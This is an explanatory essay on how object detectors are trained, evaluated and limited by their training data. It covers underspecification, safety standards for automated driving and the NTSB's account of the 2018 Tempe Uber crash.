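# Why learned object detectors only approximate the behaviour their designers want, and how training data limits where they work

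## How an object detector is trained and scored

An object detector is a program that finds objects in an image. It draws a box around each object and gives each box a class label, such as "truck" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Automated cars, robots and surveillance cameras run such programs, often on small processors with limited time and power.

To build a current detector that finds trucks, designers collect pictures, have people mark the trucks in them, and fit a large mathematical function to the marked pictures. They do not write down what a truck looks like. The resulting learned function maps images to boxes, labels and scores. It approximates the desired behaviour, which is the output the designers want for every image the detector may be given in use. How closely it does so, and for which images, depends largely on the pictures they collected.

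In a hypothetical case, a team wants a program that finds trucks in drone images. The drone flew mostly by day in the dry season, so most of the images show those conditions. The team marks the trucks and trains a detector on the marked images.

### From a picture to a list of boxes

Many of the field's conventions come from a yearly competition that began in 2005. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, by its organisers Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, separates classification, which means deciding whether an image contains any object of a given class, from detection, which means finding where each such object is. For a drone picture with three trucks and a shed, a truck classifier only has to output "yes", while a truck detector has to put one box around each truck and none on the shed.

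The box is usually an upright rectangle described by four numbers. Everingham and colleagues call this a compromise. It fits a bus well and a person with outstretched arms badly, but annotators can draw it quickly. In aerial pictures, the box around a diagonally parked truck includes a lot of bare ground, so some detectors offer rotated boxes for these pictures.

The confidence score, typically between 0 and 1, ranks the boxes. A box with a score of 0.9 ranks above one with 0.8, but the score does not by itself mean that nine in ten such boxes are right. Whoever runs the detector sets a decision threshold, and the program discards every box that scores below it. Many detectors also produce several overlapping boxes for one object and need a clean-up step, non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes its near-copies. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues,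 2026) describes a new version of the widely deployed YOLO family that is trained to give one box per object, so it can skip this step.

### The training loop

Object detectors are trained by supervised learning. *AI, Data Science and Machine Learning*, an introduction from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describes this as learning a function from examples that people have labelled with the right answer.

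Collecting the images already involves choices. COCO, the dataset most researchers use to compare detectors, holds 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, found that a web search for "dog" mostly returns large dogs in the middle of the frame, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car", which returned the cluttered scenes they wanted.

Then people label the images. For COCO, eight paid workers looked at each picture to list the kinds of object in it, which took about 20,000 hours. Marking each object took another 10,000. COCO has outlines as well as boxes, and tracing them took more than 22 hours per thousand objects, or over 55,000 hours for 2.5 million objects. The labellers also decide what counts as an object of each kind. Everingham and colleagues gave theirs written guidelines on partly hidden objects, mirrors, and mud and snow.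 The truck team will have to decide whether a burnt-out truck counts as a truck, and whether a trailer without its cab does. These decisions reach the detector only through the labelled pictures, which take the place of a written specification.

The detector contains many adjustable values, called parameters. One of the smallest recent YOLO models has 2.6 million, and others have far more. Developers rarely start training from random values. More often they take a network already trained on a larger image collection and fine-tune it, meaning they continue training it on their own pictures.

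Each round of training begins with a few labelled images. The program runs the detector on them and compares its output with the labels. A loss function turns the difference into one number, which is small when output and labels agree. For a detector the loss usually adds up several terms, some for wrong classes and some for boxes that sit in the wrong place or have the wrong size. Over the whole training set the quantity to reduce is the average

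L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where θ stands for the parameters, f_θ(xᵢ) for the detector's output on image i, yᵢ for the label of that image, ℓ for the loss on one image and n for the number of images.

To reduce it, the program computes for each parameter how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly (the gradient), and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

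θ_new = θ_old − η · (gradient of L at θ_old).

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. In practice, the program estimates the gradient from a small batch of images at a time, and many training programs refine this basic rule. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, trained pedestrian detectors for automated driving with a learning rate of 0.0001, a batch size of eight and at most 50,000 steps. Jocher and colleagues say the standard recipes for COCO use roughly 600 passes through the training images. The procedure is not guaranteed to find the best possible parameters, because it stops lowering the loss where no small step helps, and better parameters may exist further away.

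A labelled object affects the detector's parameters only if it enters the loss, and some labelled objects never do. Many YOLO detectors predict boxes from a grid of points laid over the image, and training assigns each labelled object to grid points inside its box. If the object is smaller than the grid spacing, its box may contain no points. Jocher and colleagues point out that the smallest objects can then contribute nothing to training. Their new version changes the assignment so that tiny objects always get some grid points. The assignment rule could therefore determine whether a detector learns anything from trucks that are only a few pixels long in photographs from a high-flying drone.

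When the results are good enough, the developers freeze the parameters. iPRAW's *Focus on Computational Methods in the Context of LAWS* (2017), a report by an independent expert panel on autonomous weapons, describes this as by far the most common arrangement. A frozen detector is deterministic, so the same image always gives the same boxes. It also does not adapt to new conditions, such as the start of the rainy season, until somebody trains it again.

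### Keeping some images back

Designers seek a low loss on the training images so that the detector will generalise, which means giving correct output on images that were not in the training set. A function with millions of parameters can overfit, which means it fits the training images through features that have little to do with the task and then does poorly on new ones. Dstl gives the example of a model that is meant to find tanks but becomes sensitive to green things in general.

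Developers divide their labelled images into three sets. They fit the parameters on the training set, and use the validation set to choose between versions of the detector and decide when to stop training. They use the held-out test set only at the end, to estimate the error rate. Dstl insists that no item may appear at more than one stage, and compares breaking this rule to sitting a real exam that repeats a question from the mock. In the 2007 PASCAL competition, the training, validation and test sets had 2,501, 2,510 and 4,952 images respectively.

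The rule is hard to keep, because choosing settings by their test scores also fits a detector to the test images. In 2005 Everingham and colleagues released the labels of the test images, and some entrants ran many settings on the test set and reported only the best result. The organisers called those results "optimistic". For the 2007 competition they withheld the labels until the end and accepted one result per method. COCO's organisers also withhold its test labels, as *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) notes, but researchers often publish scores on its 5,000 validation images, which anyone can use as often as they like. Feifel and colleagues chose the version of each detector that did best on a validation set that researchers also use to compare results. In *RF-DETR* (2025), Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues argue that recent detectors "implicitly overfit to COCO", because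 researchers have tuned network designs and training schedules to that one dataset for years. Published benchmark scores therefore probably overstate detectors' performance somewhat.

A test score also depends on the test set's distribution, meaning how often each kind of image occurs in it. Small accidents in how images are collected can shift this distribution. Everingham and colleagues gathered their 2007 pictures in January from the photo site Flickr, which returned the newest first, so they ended up with an above-average number of Christmas trees. The truck team splits its pictures at random, so its test set has the same mix as its training set, mostly daylight and mostly dry season. The score estimates how well the detector works on that mix, and it applies to real flights only if they have the same mix.

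### Hits, misses and false alarms

To score a detector, one first has to say when a box is right. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one of them covers.

The intersection over union (IoU) of two boxes is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they do not touch. Suppose a labelled truck is 40 pixels long and 20 wide, and the detector outputs a box of the same size, shifted 10 pixels along the truck's length. The two boxes share 30 × 20 = 600 pixels and together cover 800 + 800 − 600 = 1,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With a shift of 15 pixels, it falls to about 0.45. Everingham and colleagues accept a box if the IoU exceeds 0.5. They deliberately set this threshold low because the people who draw the labelled boxes are not exact.

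The scoring program goes through the boxes from the highest score down and matches each to a labelled object if it can. A match is a true positive. A box without a match is a false positive, or false alarm, and so is a second box on an object that already has one. A labelled object that no box matches is a false negative, or miss. Four rates follow:

- precision = true positives / all boxes that the detector outputs
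- recall = true positives / all labelled objects
- miss rate = misses / all labelled objects = 1 − recall
- false positives per image = false positives / number of images

The percentage of correct answers would be a useless score for a truck detector. Nearly every spot in an image contains no truck, so a detector that never outputs a box would be right almost everywhere.

In a small example, again with invented figures, the truck team tests its detector on 20 images containing 10 trucks, and the detector outputs 12 boxes. Ranked from highest score to lowest, boxes 1 to 4, 6, 7, 9 and 11 are correct, so the detector finds 8 of the 10 trucks. Box 5 is on a water tank, box 8 is on a shed roof, box 10 is on a boulder, and box 12 is a second box on a truck already found. Five boxes score above 0.8, eight above 0.5, and all twelve above 0.1.

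| Threshold | Boxes kept | Trucks found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Miss rate | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 40% | 60% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 75% | 60% | 40% | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 67% | 80% | 20% | 0.20 |

Average precision (AP) summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. Everingham and colleagues calculate it using eleven recall levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For each level, they take the best precision the detector reaches at that recall or higher, then average the eleven values. Here the precision is 1 for the levels up to 0.4, because the first four boxes are all correct. It is 6/7 at 0.5 and 0.6, 7/9 at 0.7, and 8/11 at 0.8. It is zero at 0.9 and 1.0, because the detector never finds the last two trucks. The average is about 0.75.

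COCO's main score is stricter. It averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and then over all classes, according to *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms*. The result is usually quoted on a scale from 0 to 100. Jocher and colleagues report scores between 40.9 and 57.5 for the different sizes of YOLO26, and Robinson and colleagues claim the first real-time detector above 60. Because the score combines misses, false alarms and loosely fitting boxes, the miss rate cannot be worked out from it, and a score of 60 does not mean that the detector finds 60 per cent of the objects.

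The standard score in pedestrian detection is the geometric mean of a detector's miss rates at nine settings, from 0.01 to 1 false alarms per image. The score depends on which pedestrians are counted. The customary "reasonable" subset includes those at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65 per cent visible. In a comparison by Feifel and colleagues, one detector scores 8.7 per cent on this subset and 32.6 per cent on less visible pedestrians. Feifel and colleagues also show that the subset can leave out a person standing directly in front of the car.

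### What moving the threshold can and cannot do

The rows of the truck table describe the same detector, with the same parameters and the same score for each box. The team changes only the threshold, which is the minimum score for a box to count as a detection. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.1 finds four more trucks but adds three false alarms.

Where to set the score threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the detector has no information about. For automated driving, Feifel and colleagues treat misses as the main danger, but add that randomly scattered false alarms also disrupt the car badly. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) gives 0.1 false alarms per image as a reasonable working condition for a real system. At that setting, the truck detector misses four trucks in ten. Benchmark scores are computed at a lower threshold. Feifel and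 colleagues keep every box that scores above 0.01, and Robinson and colleagues use the same threshold, which they call standard, when they re-measure two earlier YOLO models. In a real system, that threshold would probably produce more false alarms than an operator would tolerate.

Two trucks in the example have no box at any threshold in the table. Suppose both appear in the few test pictures taken at dusk, and the detector scores their locations near zero, about the same as bare ground. A threshold low enough to include them would also include boxes all over the picture. To find these trucks, the team has to change the learned function by training again, most likely with other pictures.

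## Specifying behaviour by rules and by examples

The truck team can retrain its detector with pictures taken at dusk, and the new version will probably find more trucks at dusk. The team cannot add a rule telling the detector to count trucks in poor light as trucks, because the detector consists of parameters and has no place for such a rule.

The desired behaviour, the specification and the learned function are different things. Let X be the set of all images the detector may receive in use, and let f*(x) be the desired output for an image x in X. Much of the desired behaviour exists only in the designers' heads, and they may not have decided what they want for some images, such as one of a burnt-out truck. A specification is a written statement of the correct output for every input of a stated kind, including inputs nobody has seen. A programmer with a specification can try to show that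 a program meets it for every x in X. Training has the much weaker aim of bringing the learned function's output f_θ(xᵢ) close to the label yᵢ for n particular images.

### A written trigger and a trained detector

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross on human control over weapons, describes how many existing air defence systems work. Sensors detect an incoming object, and the control software fires the weapon if the object has a certain speed and course. In symbols:

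fire if v_min ≤ v ≤ v_max and the trajectory belongs to T,

where v is the object's speed and T is the set of trajectories that the engineers have listed as threats.

The engineers chose v_min, v_max and T, and anyone with the rule can work out the response to an object that has never flown. If the engineers raise the lower limit from 200 to 250 metres per second, the response changes only for objects between those two speeds.

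The developers of a detector also choose the pictures, the labelling guidelines, the loss function, the architecture (the layout of the network's layers and connections) and the decision threshold. Each choice affects the output, but none determines which boxes the detector will output for a particular new picture. The effects are also hard to confine. If the truck team adds 500 dusk pictures and retrains the detector, this adjusts the same parameters that produce the boxes at noon, so the team has to repeat its tests to find out whether the noon results got worse. Even an unchanged training set does not determine the result. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that training can end in any of several optima, which makes it hard to debug a network or to reuse an earlier safety assessment.

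According to one argument, developers influence a detector's behaviour but don't dictate it. Nobody can write a complete specification of a class such as "pedestrian", and a finite set of examples doesn't determine the correct output for most other images. Many different functions fit the examples equally well, and training selects one of them based on features that nobody chose.

### Why nobody writes the rule for "pedestrian"

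ISO 26262 is the international safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles. The version that Salay and colleagues analysed assumed that engineers fully specify what each software component must do, refine the specification step by step, and check each step against the one before. An assessor can then trace a line of code back to the hazard it is meant to prevent.

For a pedestrian detector, this chain lacks its middle link, a statement of which inputs count as pedestrians. Engineers can write the top-level requirement, "identify pedestrians", and link it to the hazard of running someone over. They can also write down what data they need. But Salay and colleagues, who credit the point to earlier work by Spanfelner and others, suggest that the statement in between may be "inherently unspecifiable". "Pedestrian" is an everyday category, and there is evidence that people grasp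 such categories partly through examples, so that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions captures them.

"Pedestrian" is hard to define in words. "A person on foot" leaves out someone in a wheelchair. "A person who is not in a vehicle" includes cyclists, whom most driving systems treat as a separate class, and leaves unclear how to classify someone pushing a bicycle. Better wording would settle some of these cases, but the detector's input is a grid of pixel values, and nobody knows how to define "person" in terms of those values. The guidelines that labellers follow are a kind of specification, but they work because the labellers can already recognise people.

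This premise is based on what people have managed to write and has not been proved. Salay and colleagues conclude from it that if nobody can specify the task, learning from examples may be the only way to build the component, and a standard that requires a complete specification has to relax that requirement for such components.

This limits how engineers can check a detector for safety. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, assessed which of the software-checking methods recommended by ISO 26262 engineers can still use when a specification or a readable implementation is missing, counting highly recommended methods double. Without a specification, but with a readable implementation, 50 per cent of the verification methods and 52 per cent of the testing methods remain. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, the figures are 26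 and 97 per cent. A neural-network detector has neither, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain. These percentages are rough because they depend on how Salay and Czarnecki judged each method.

### What the examples leave open

Salay and Czarnecki argue that the training set is a poor substitute for the missing specification because it covers only the cases it contains, whereas a specification can cover infinitely many.

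A colour picture of 640 by 640 pixels consists of about 1.2 million values, each between 0 and 255, so the number of possible pictures has nearly three million digits. Almost all of them would look like static. Only a tiny fraction could come from a drone over a road, but even those outnumber the pictures in any dataset that people could label. The training set gives the right output only for the pictures that people have labelled, so something else has to determine the output for all the others.

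Training adjusts a network to bring its output closer to the labels, so good output on the training pictures is expected, and finishing the training does not count as checking the result. Salay and colleagues call such a network correct by construction with respect to its training set, up to the limits of the network and the learning method.

Two functions can agree on all the data and still differ elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a standard epidemic model that has only two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average length of an infection D. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D. The early case counts therefore determine this difference, but not β and D individually. For example, β = 0.4 per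 day with D = 5 days and β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early counts equally well. But the first pair implies that about 15 per cent of the population is infected at the peak, and the second about 30 per cent. Which pair the fitting program returns depends on the value of D at which it starts its search.

A detector has millions of parameters instead of two. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many functions that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. A developer who looks only at that score can't tell these functions apart, so they get an arbitrary one.

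Network designs and training methods favour some functions over others. Researchers call this preference inductive bias, and it is why detectors generalise at all. But developers mostly pick starting values and step sizes to make training run smoothly, not to decide which features of a truck the network should respond to.

Suppose every truck in the dry-season pictures casts a hard shadow. A function that responds to cabs and cargo beds fits those pictures, and so does one that responds to a pale rectangle with a dark edge. Only the second fails under cloud, where trucks cast no hard shadows. The team specified neither function, and both score the same on its test set because the trucks there cast the same shadows.

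Training data can also reward the use of the wrong feature. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Because the marks helped predict the diagnosis, a network that ignored them would have scored worse on similar pictures. Every training run therefore favours using such a feature, whereas in the shadow case the pictures favour neither function.

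### Fifty networks from one recipe

If misleading data were the only problem, networks trained in the same way on the same pictures should all fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, which name the object in a picture but draw no boxes. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common network design, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The researchers also fine-tuned a larger network, Big Transfer (BiT), on ImageNet 30 times with different seeds and starting distributions. BiT had already been trained on the far bigger JFT-300M collection.

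They then measured accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on two harder sets. ImageNet-C contains the same pictures with defects such as blur, applied here at full strength. ObjectNet contains new photographs of familiar kinds of object in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
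|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The 50 ResNet copies score nearly the same on ordinary pictures. On pixelated ones their scores are spread more than twenty times as widely, with a better copy getting about 24 per cent right and a worse one about 15. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between scores on ordinary pictures and scores on the ImageNet-C tests, so the ordinary score doesn't help a developer pick the better copy. A developer who wants a network that copes with pixelation has to anticipate the problem and test for it.

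Results in the same table also limit the claim. All 50 copies lose about 50 points on ObjectNet and differ from one another by a fraction of a point, so the shared drop matters far more on that test than the random seed. The BiT runs are much more accurate than the ResNet runs on every harder test, but under altered contrast their accuracy varies more from run to run.

Underspecification also appears when the camera changes. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random starting values. The copies' accuracy varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. In two copies, the scores matched the true frequency of disease equally well on the familiar cameras but to markedly different degrees on the new one. The new-camera set had only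 287 pictures, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set, but the researchers calculate that sampling error alone would produce such a difference in variation less than one time in a hundred.

None of these networks is an object detector, so the experiments don't measure how large the spread is for detectors. But detectors use the same kind of network and training method, and they must also learn box positions, so there is little reason to expect them to avoid the problem.

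### Imperfect rules, repeatable outputs and added guards

Hand-written rules can also produce behaviour their designers don't want. Under the air-defence rule, the system fires at anything with the listed speed and trajectory, which could include a friendly aircraft. The ICRC notes that air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could switch them off. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that ordinary programs have bugs, and therefore an error rate.

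This is correct, so a written rule does not guarantee a good result. But the engineer who writes the rule still determines the output. If the rule fires at a friendly aircraft, an investigator can point to the condition that the aircraft met, which some engineer chose, wisely or not. If a detector marks a boulder as a truck, the investigator finds millions of parameters, none of which anyone chose for its effect on boulders. The contrast is weaker in large programs because, as the ICRC acknowledges, complexity makes the behaviour of rule-based software hard to predict too. Control can also matter less than accuracy. An engineer who wrote a pedestrian detector by hand would control every line of it, but the detector would probably miss most pedestrians.

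A frozen network is deterministic, so its output is repeatable, but that does not mean its developers chose that output. They could as easily have got a different fixed function. Each of the 50 ResNet copies is deterministic, yet two copies give different answers on about 25 per cent of ordinary pictures of the classes that also occur in ObjectNet, and on about 51 per cent of the ObjectNet pictures themselves. Part of the rise comes from lower accuracy, since two wrong answers can also differ.

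Because the detector is deterministic, the truck team can rerun a picture on which it failed and study the failure. Determinism helps less with predicting how the detector will handle new pictures, because a drone never takes the same picture twice. A metre of altitude or a passing cloud changes the input, and the team has no earlier output for the new input.

Developers can take back some control with partial specifications and hand-written guards. Nobody can define a pedestrian completely, but some things are true of every pedestrian. Salay and colleagues suggest the rule that a pedestrian is less than nine feet (about 2.7 metres) tall. A few lines of code can discard any detected "pedestrian" that measures more. Unlike any property of the learned function, this check holds for every input, seen or unseen, provided the object's distance is measured soundly. The filter can remove false alarms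 but can't recover pedestrians the detector missed, and it would wrongly discard a performer on stilts.

Salay and colleagues also propose running several recognisers, built on different networks and training sets, and treating a disagreement between them as a warning. Copies of ResNet-50 disagree more often on ObjectNet's harder pictures, as the scheme requires. But two copies agree on about 49 per cent of these pictures, while each is right on only about 26 per cent, so they must give the same wrong answer on at least 23 per cent, and the scheme would miss those errors. These copies shared their training pictures and design. Recognisers that share neither should have fewer errors in common, though probably still some.

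A third proposal is a "safety envelope", a set of actions that engineers know to be safe, from which the learned component may choose. For example, a delivery robot that can never exceed walking pace will do limited harm however badly its detector performs. The envelope limits the consequences of the detector's errors without correcting the errors themselves. It can fail if it depends on wrong information. Engineers can write the rule "drive fast only when no pedestrian is near" by hand, but applying it still relies on the detector to identify pedestrians.

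Salay and colleagues think more or better training data alone is unlikely ever to bring the error rate low enough for the functions where failure is most dangerous, so they would make fault-tolerance measures like these compulsory for those functions. The guards restore control only over properties that somebody thought of and could write down, and the learned function still determines the rest of the behaviour.

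### Predicting the process and predicting the outcome

The dispute over determinism is partly about the word "predictable", which the ICRC uses in a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, a system is predictable if its users know how it carries out its task. In the broad sense, it is predictable if they know what will happen when they use it in given circumstances. Reliability is a separate measure of how often the system fails.

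An anti-personnel landmine may be highly reliable and predictable in the narrow sense, since it explodes whenever anything above a certain weight presses on it. In the broad sense it is very unpredictable, because whoever laid it does not know who will step on it or when. The air-defence trigger is predictable and unpredictable in the same ways, although its operators can narrow the range of outcomes by choosing where and when to switch it on.

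A trained detector is also much harder to predict than the air-defence rule. A developer can print every multiplication that leads from a picture to its boxes, so in one sense the process is fully known. But the developer has no description short enough to predict the output for a new picture without running the program. For the air-defence rule, two numbers and a list of trajectories are enough to predict the output.

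A system's outcomes can also be predictable when its process is obscure. A factory might use a detector, mounted above a conveyor belt under a fixed lamp, to find one kind of machine part. Nobody could summarise its learned function, but after a month of use the staff would know quite well what it would do the next day, because the pictures would be much like those it had already processed. The ICRC points out that a system that works predictably in one environment may stop doing so in another, which is why limits on where and when it is used can serve as a means of control. Such limits make the outcomes more predictable without making the process easier to understand.

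### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo controlled by an automated driving system that Uber was developing. The ICRC describes the crash as a false negative, in which the system failed to identify a pedestrian and did not brake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* contains a timeline, based on recorded data, of how the system classified the woman and where it predicted she would go.

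| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Static, partly in the car's path |
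| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The system detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away, and tracked it until the crash. But it did not classify the object as a pedestrian or predict that it would cross.

The classification was probably the learned part. The *Vehicle Automation Report* does not state how Uber built the classifier, but the ICRC observes that self-driving cars generally used machine learning to interpret images and hand-written rules for decisions and control. In the timeline, nearly all the classifications come from lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so the classifier was not strictly an image-based detector. If it was learned, it is an example of the problem described above. Its developers wanted it to output "pedestrian" for a woman pushing a bicycle at night, but it output "vehicle", "other"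 and "bicycle" in turn.

In one sentence, the investigators write that the system never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her goal because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. But the same document describes how the system handled pedestrians away from crosswalks, so it must have been able to classify people as pedestrians there. The missing crosswalk therefore explains the error in predicting her goal better than the failure to classify her.

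The system predicted paths using rules that people had written, which the NTSB describes. Whenever an object's classification changed, the system predicted a new path without using the object's earlier positions. It treated objects classified as "other" as stationary. It assigned a bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could extrapolate their movement if it continuously classified them as pedestrians. The design did not account for people who cross in the middle of a block.

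Under these rules, the unstable classification proved fatal. The woman was moving steadily across the road, and her successive positions would have shown this however the system classified her. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car almost 50 metres from her 2.5 seconds before impact. Even within the system's own limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres. If the rules had kept her earlier positions, the wrong labels might have done no harm. A correct and stable label might also have saved her under the existing rules, since the system could then have extrapolated her path.

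Another hand-written rule took effect 1.2 seconds before impact, when the system finally predicted a collision. In an emergency, the rule suppressed braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The rule was the kind of guard against detection errors that Salay and colleagues recommend in principle, but here it used up most of the time left before impact. After that second, the system planned only a gradual slowdown, because its design did not allow hard braking that would make a crash less severe without preventing it.

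The human operator also failed to prevent the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It finds that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it lists Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving.

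Hand-written rules contributed to the Tempe crash along with misclassification, which is evidence against assuming that hand-written parts are safer. The two kinds of fault needed different repairs. Once investigators had found the rule that discarded an object's earlier positions, engineers could see what was wrong with it and write one that kept them. They also removed the one-second delay before braking and allowed emergency braking to make a crash less severe. Unless Uber's classifier was itself a set of rules, engineers could not correct its errors in the same way. They could only change what went into it and test the results.

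Uber later replayed the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software. The company told the NTSB that this version correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, when she was about 88 metres away, and started to brake more than four seconds before impact. The replay tested only one scene, which the engineers already knew. The new version also changed more than the rules, so the replay cannot show how much each change contributed.

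## What a good test result does and does not guarantee

Uber's replay covered a single scene. Developers estimate how a detector will perform on unrecorded scenes by running it on thousands of held-out images. A standard result in statistics limits how far the measured error rate can be from the true one. This limit holds for any detector, however opaque, but only if the images it processes in use come from the same distribution as the test images.

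### Three parts of the error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the error of a learned function into parts with different causes. Let E(f) be the loss of a function f, averaged over the whole distribution that supplies the training images, and let f* again stand for the desired behaviour, which has the lowest average loss. Training searches a family of functions, namely all those that one network architecture can produce with some setting of its parameters. Three members of this family matter:

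- f_best has the lowest average loss over the whole distribution.
- f_n has the lowest loss on the n training images.
- f_θ is the function that training actually returns.

The learned function's excess error is then

E(f_θ) − E(f*) = [E(f_best) − E(f*)] + [E(f_n) − E(f_best)] + [E(f_θ) − E(f_n)].

The brackets are, in order, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. Approximation error comes from what the architecture cannot express. If the network shrinks every picture until a truck covers two pixels, no setting of its parameters will separate trucks from boulders. Estimation error comes from the finite sample. If green trucks are common on the flights but, by bad luck, rare in the training pictures, the function that best fits those pictures may do badly on green trucks. Optimisation error comes from training that stops at parameters that are not the best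 ones for the training pictures.

A larger network lowers the approximation error but, in Bottou and Bousquet's analysis, raises the estimation error. Using more pictures lowers the estimation error. A longer search lowers the optimisation error but takes more computing time. When computing time is scarcer than pictures, fitting less exactly and training on more pictures can give a better result. Bottou and Bousquet calculate the rates of improvement for functions that are linear in their parameters. The division into three errors also applies to deep networks, but the rates may not, because these networks are not linear in their parameters.

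All three parts are averages over the distribution that the training images came from. A detector that relies on trucks' hard shadows works in the dry season, so this reliance adds nothing to any of them. Its failure under cloud appears only in an average over a different set of images.

### A suitable network exists

The universal approximation theorem is the usual reason for thinking that networks can represent almost any task. George Cybenko proved an early version in 1989. According to the theorem, for any continuous function g on a closed and bounded set of inputs, such as pixel values between 0 and 255, and any tolerance ε > 0, some network with one hidden layer and finitely many units gives an output within ε of g at every input in the set. Roughly, each unit contributes one smooth step, and a sum of enough steps can approximate any continuous shape.

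The theorem therefore concerns the approximation error, which a large enough network can make as small as anyone likes, but it puts no practical limit on how many units that takes. It also starts from g, whereas the truck team has only labels for some pictures. The theorem does not address estimation or optimisation, so it does not guarantee that gradient steps from those labels will lead to the suitable network. It also applies to unwanted functions. For example, there is a network that finds every truck by day and none at night, and it fits a set of daytime pictures perfectly.

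### How far to trust a measured error rate

Upper bounds on a detector's error, calculated from the size of the network and the training set, tend to be much higher than the actual error, as Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) note in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. Developers therefore rely on held-out tests.

Suppose a test has n independent cases, each of which counts as 1 if the detector gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Let p be the true error rate and p̂ the measured one. Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963, states that

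P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the margin at 95 per cent confidence, t = √(ln 40 / 2n).

| Independent test cases | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 |

Hoeffding's formula does not include the number of parameters or the kind of function, so a team can know a detector's error rate to within 1.4 points even if nobody understands how the detector works. This margin is slightly wider than necessary. For 10,000 images, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) uses an exact method for yes-or-no outcomes and gets a margin of at most one point.

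The formula assumes that the team stopped changing the detector before looking at the test results. If the team instead tests 100 finished versions and keeps the best, the margin has to hold for all 100 at once, and with 10,000 test cases it grows from 1.4 to 2.0 points. This increase is small, but it becomes harder to calculate if the team adjusts each version in response to the previous one's score.

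Independence is harder to get, because a detector that misses a truck in one frame will probably miss it in the next. A drone that circles one truck for a minute may record 1,500 frames, so ten thousand frames from twenty such flights are closer to twenty independent cases than to ten thousand. Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to the miss rate, because the miss rate is an average over trucks. Average precision depends on how all the boxes rank against one another, so a team that wants a margin of error for it needs other methods.

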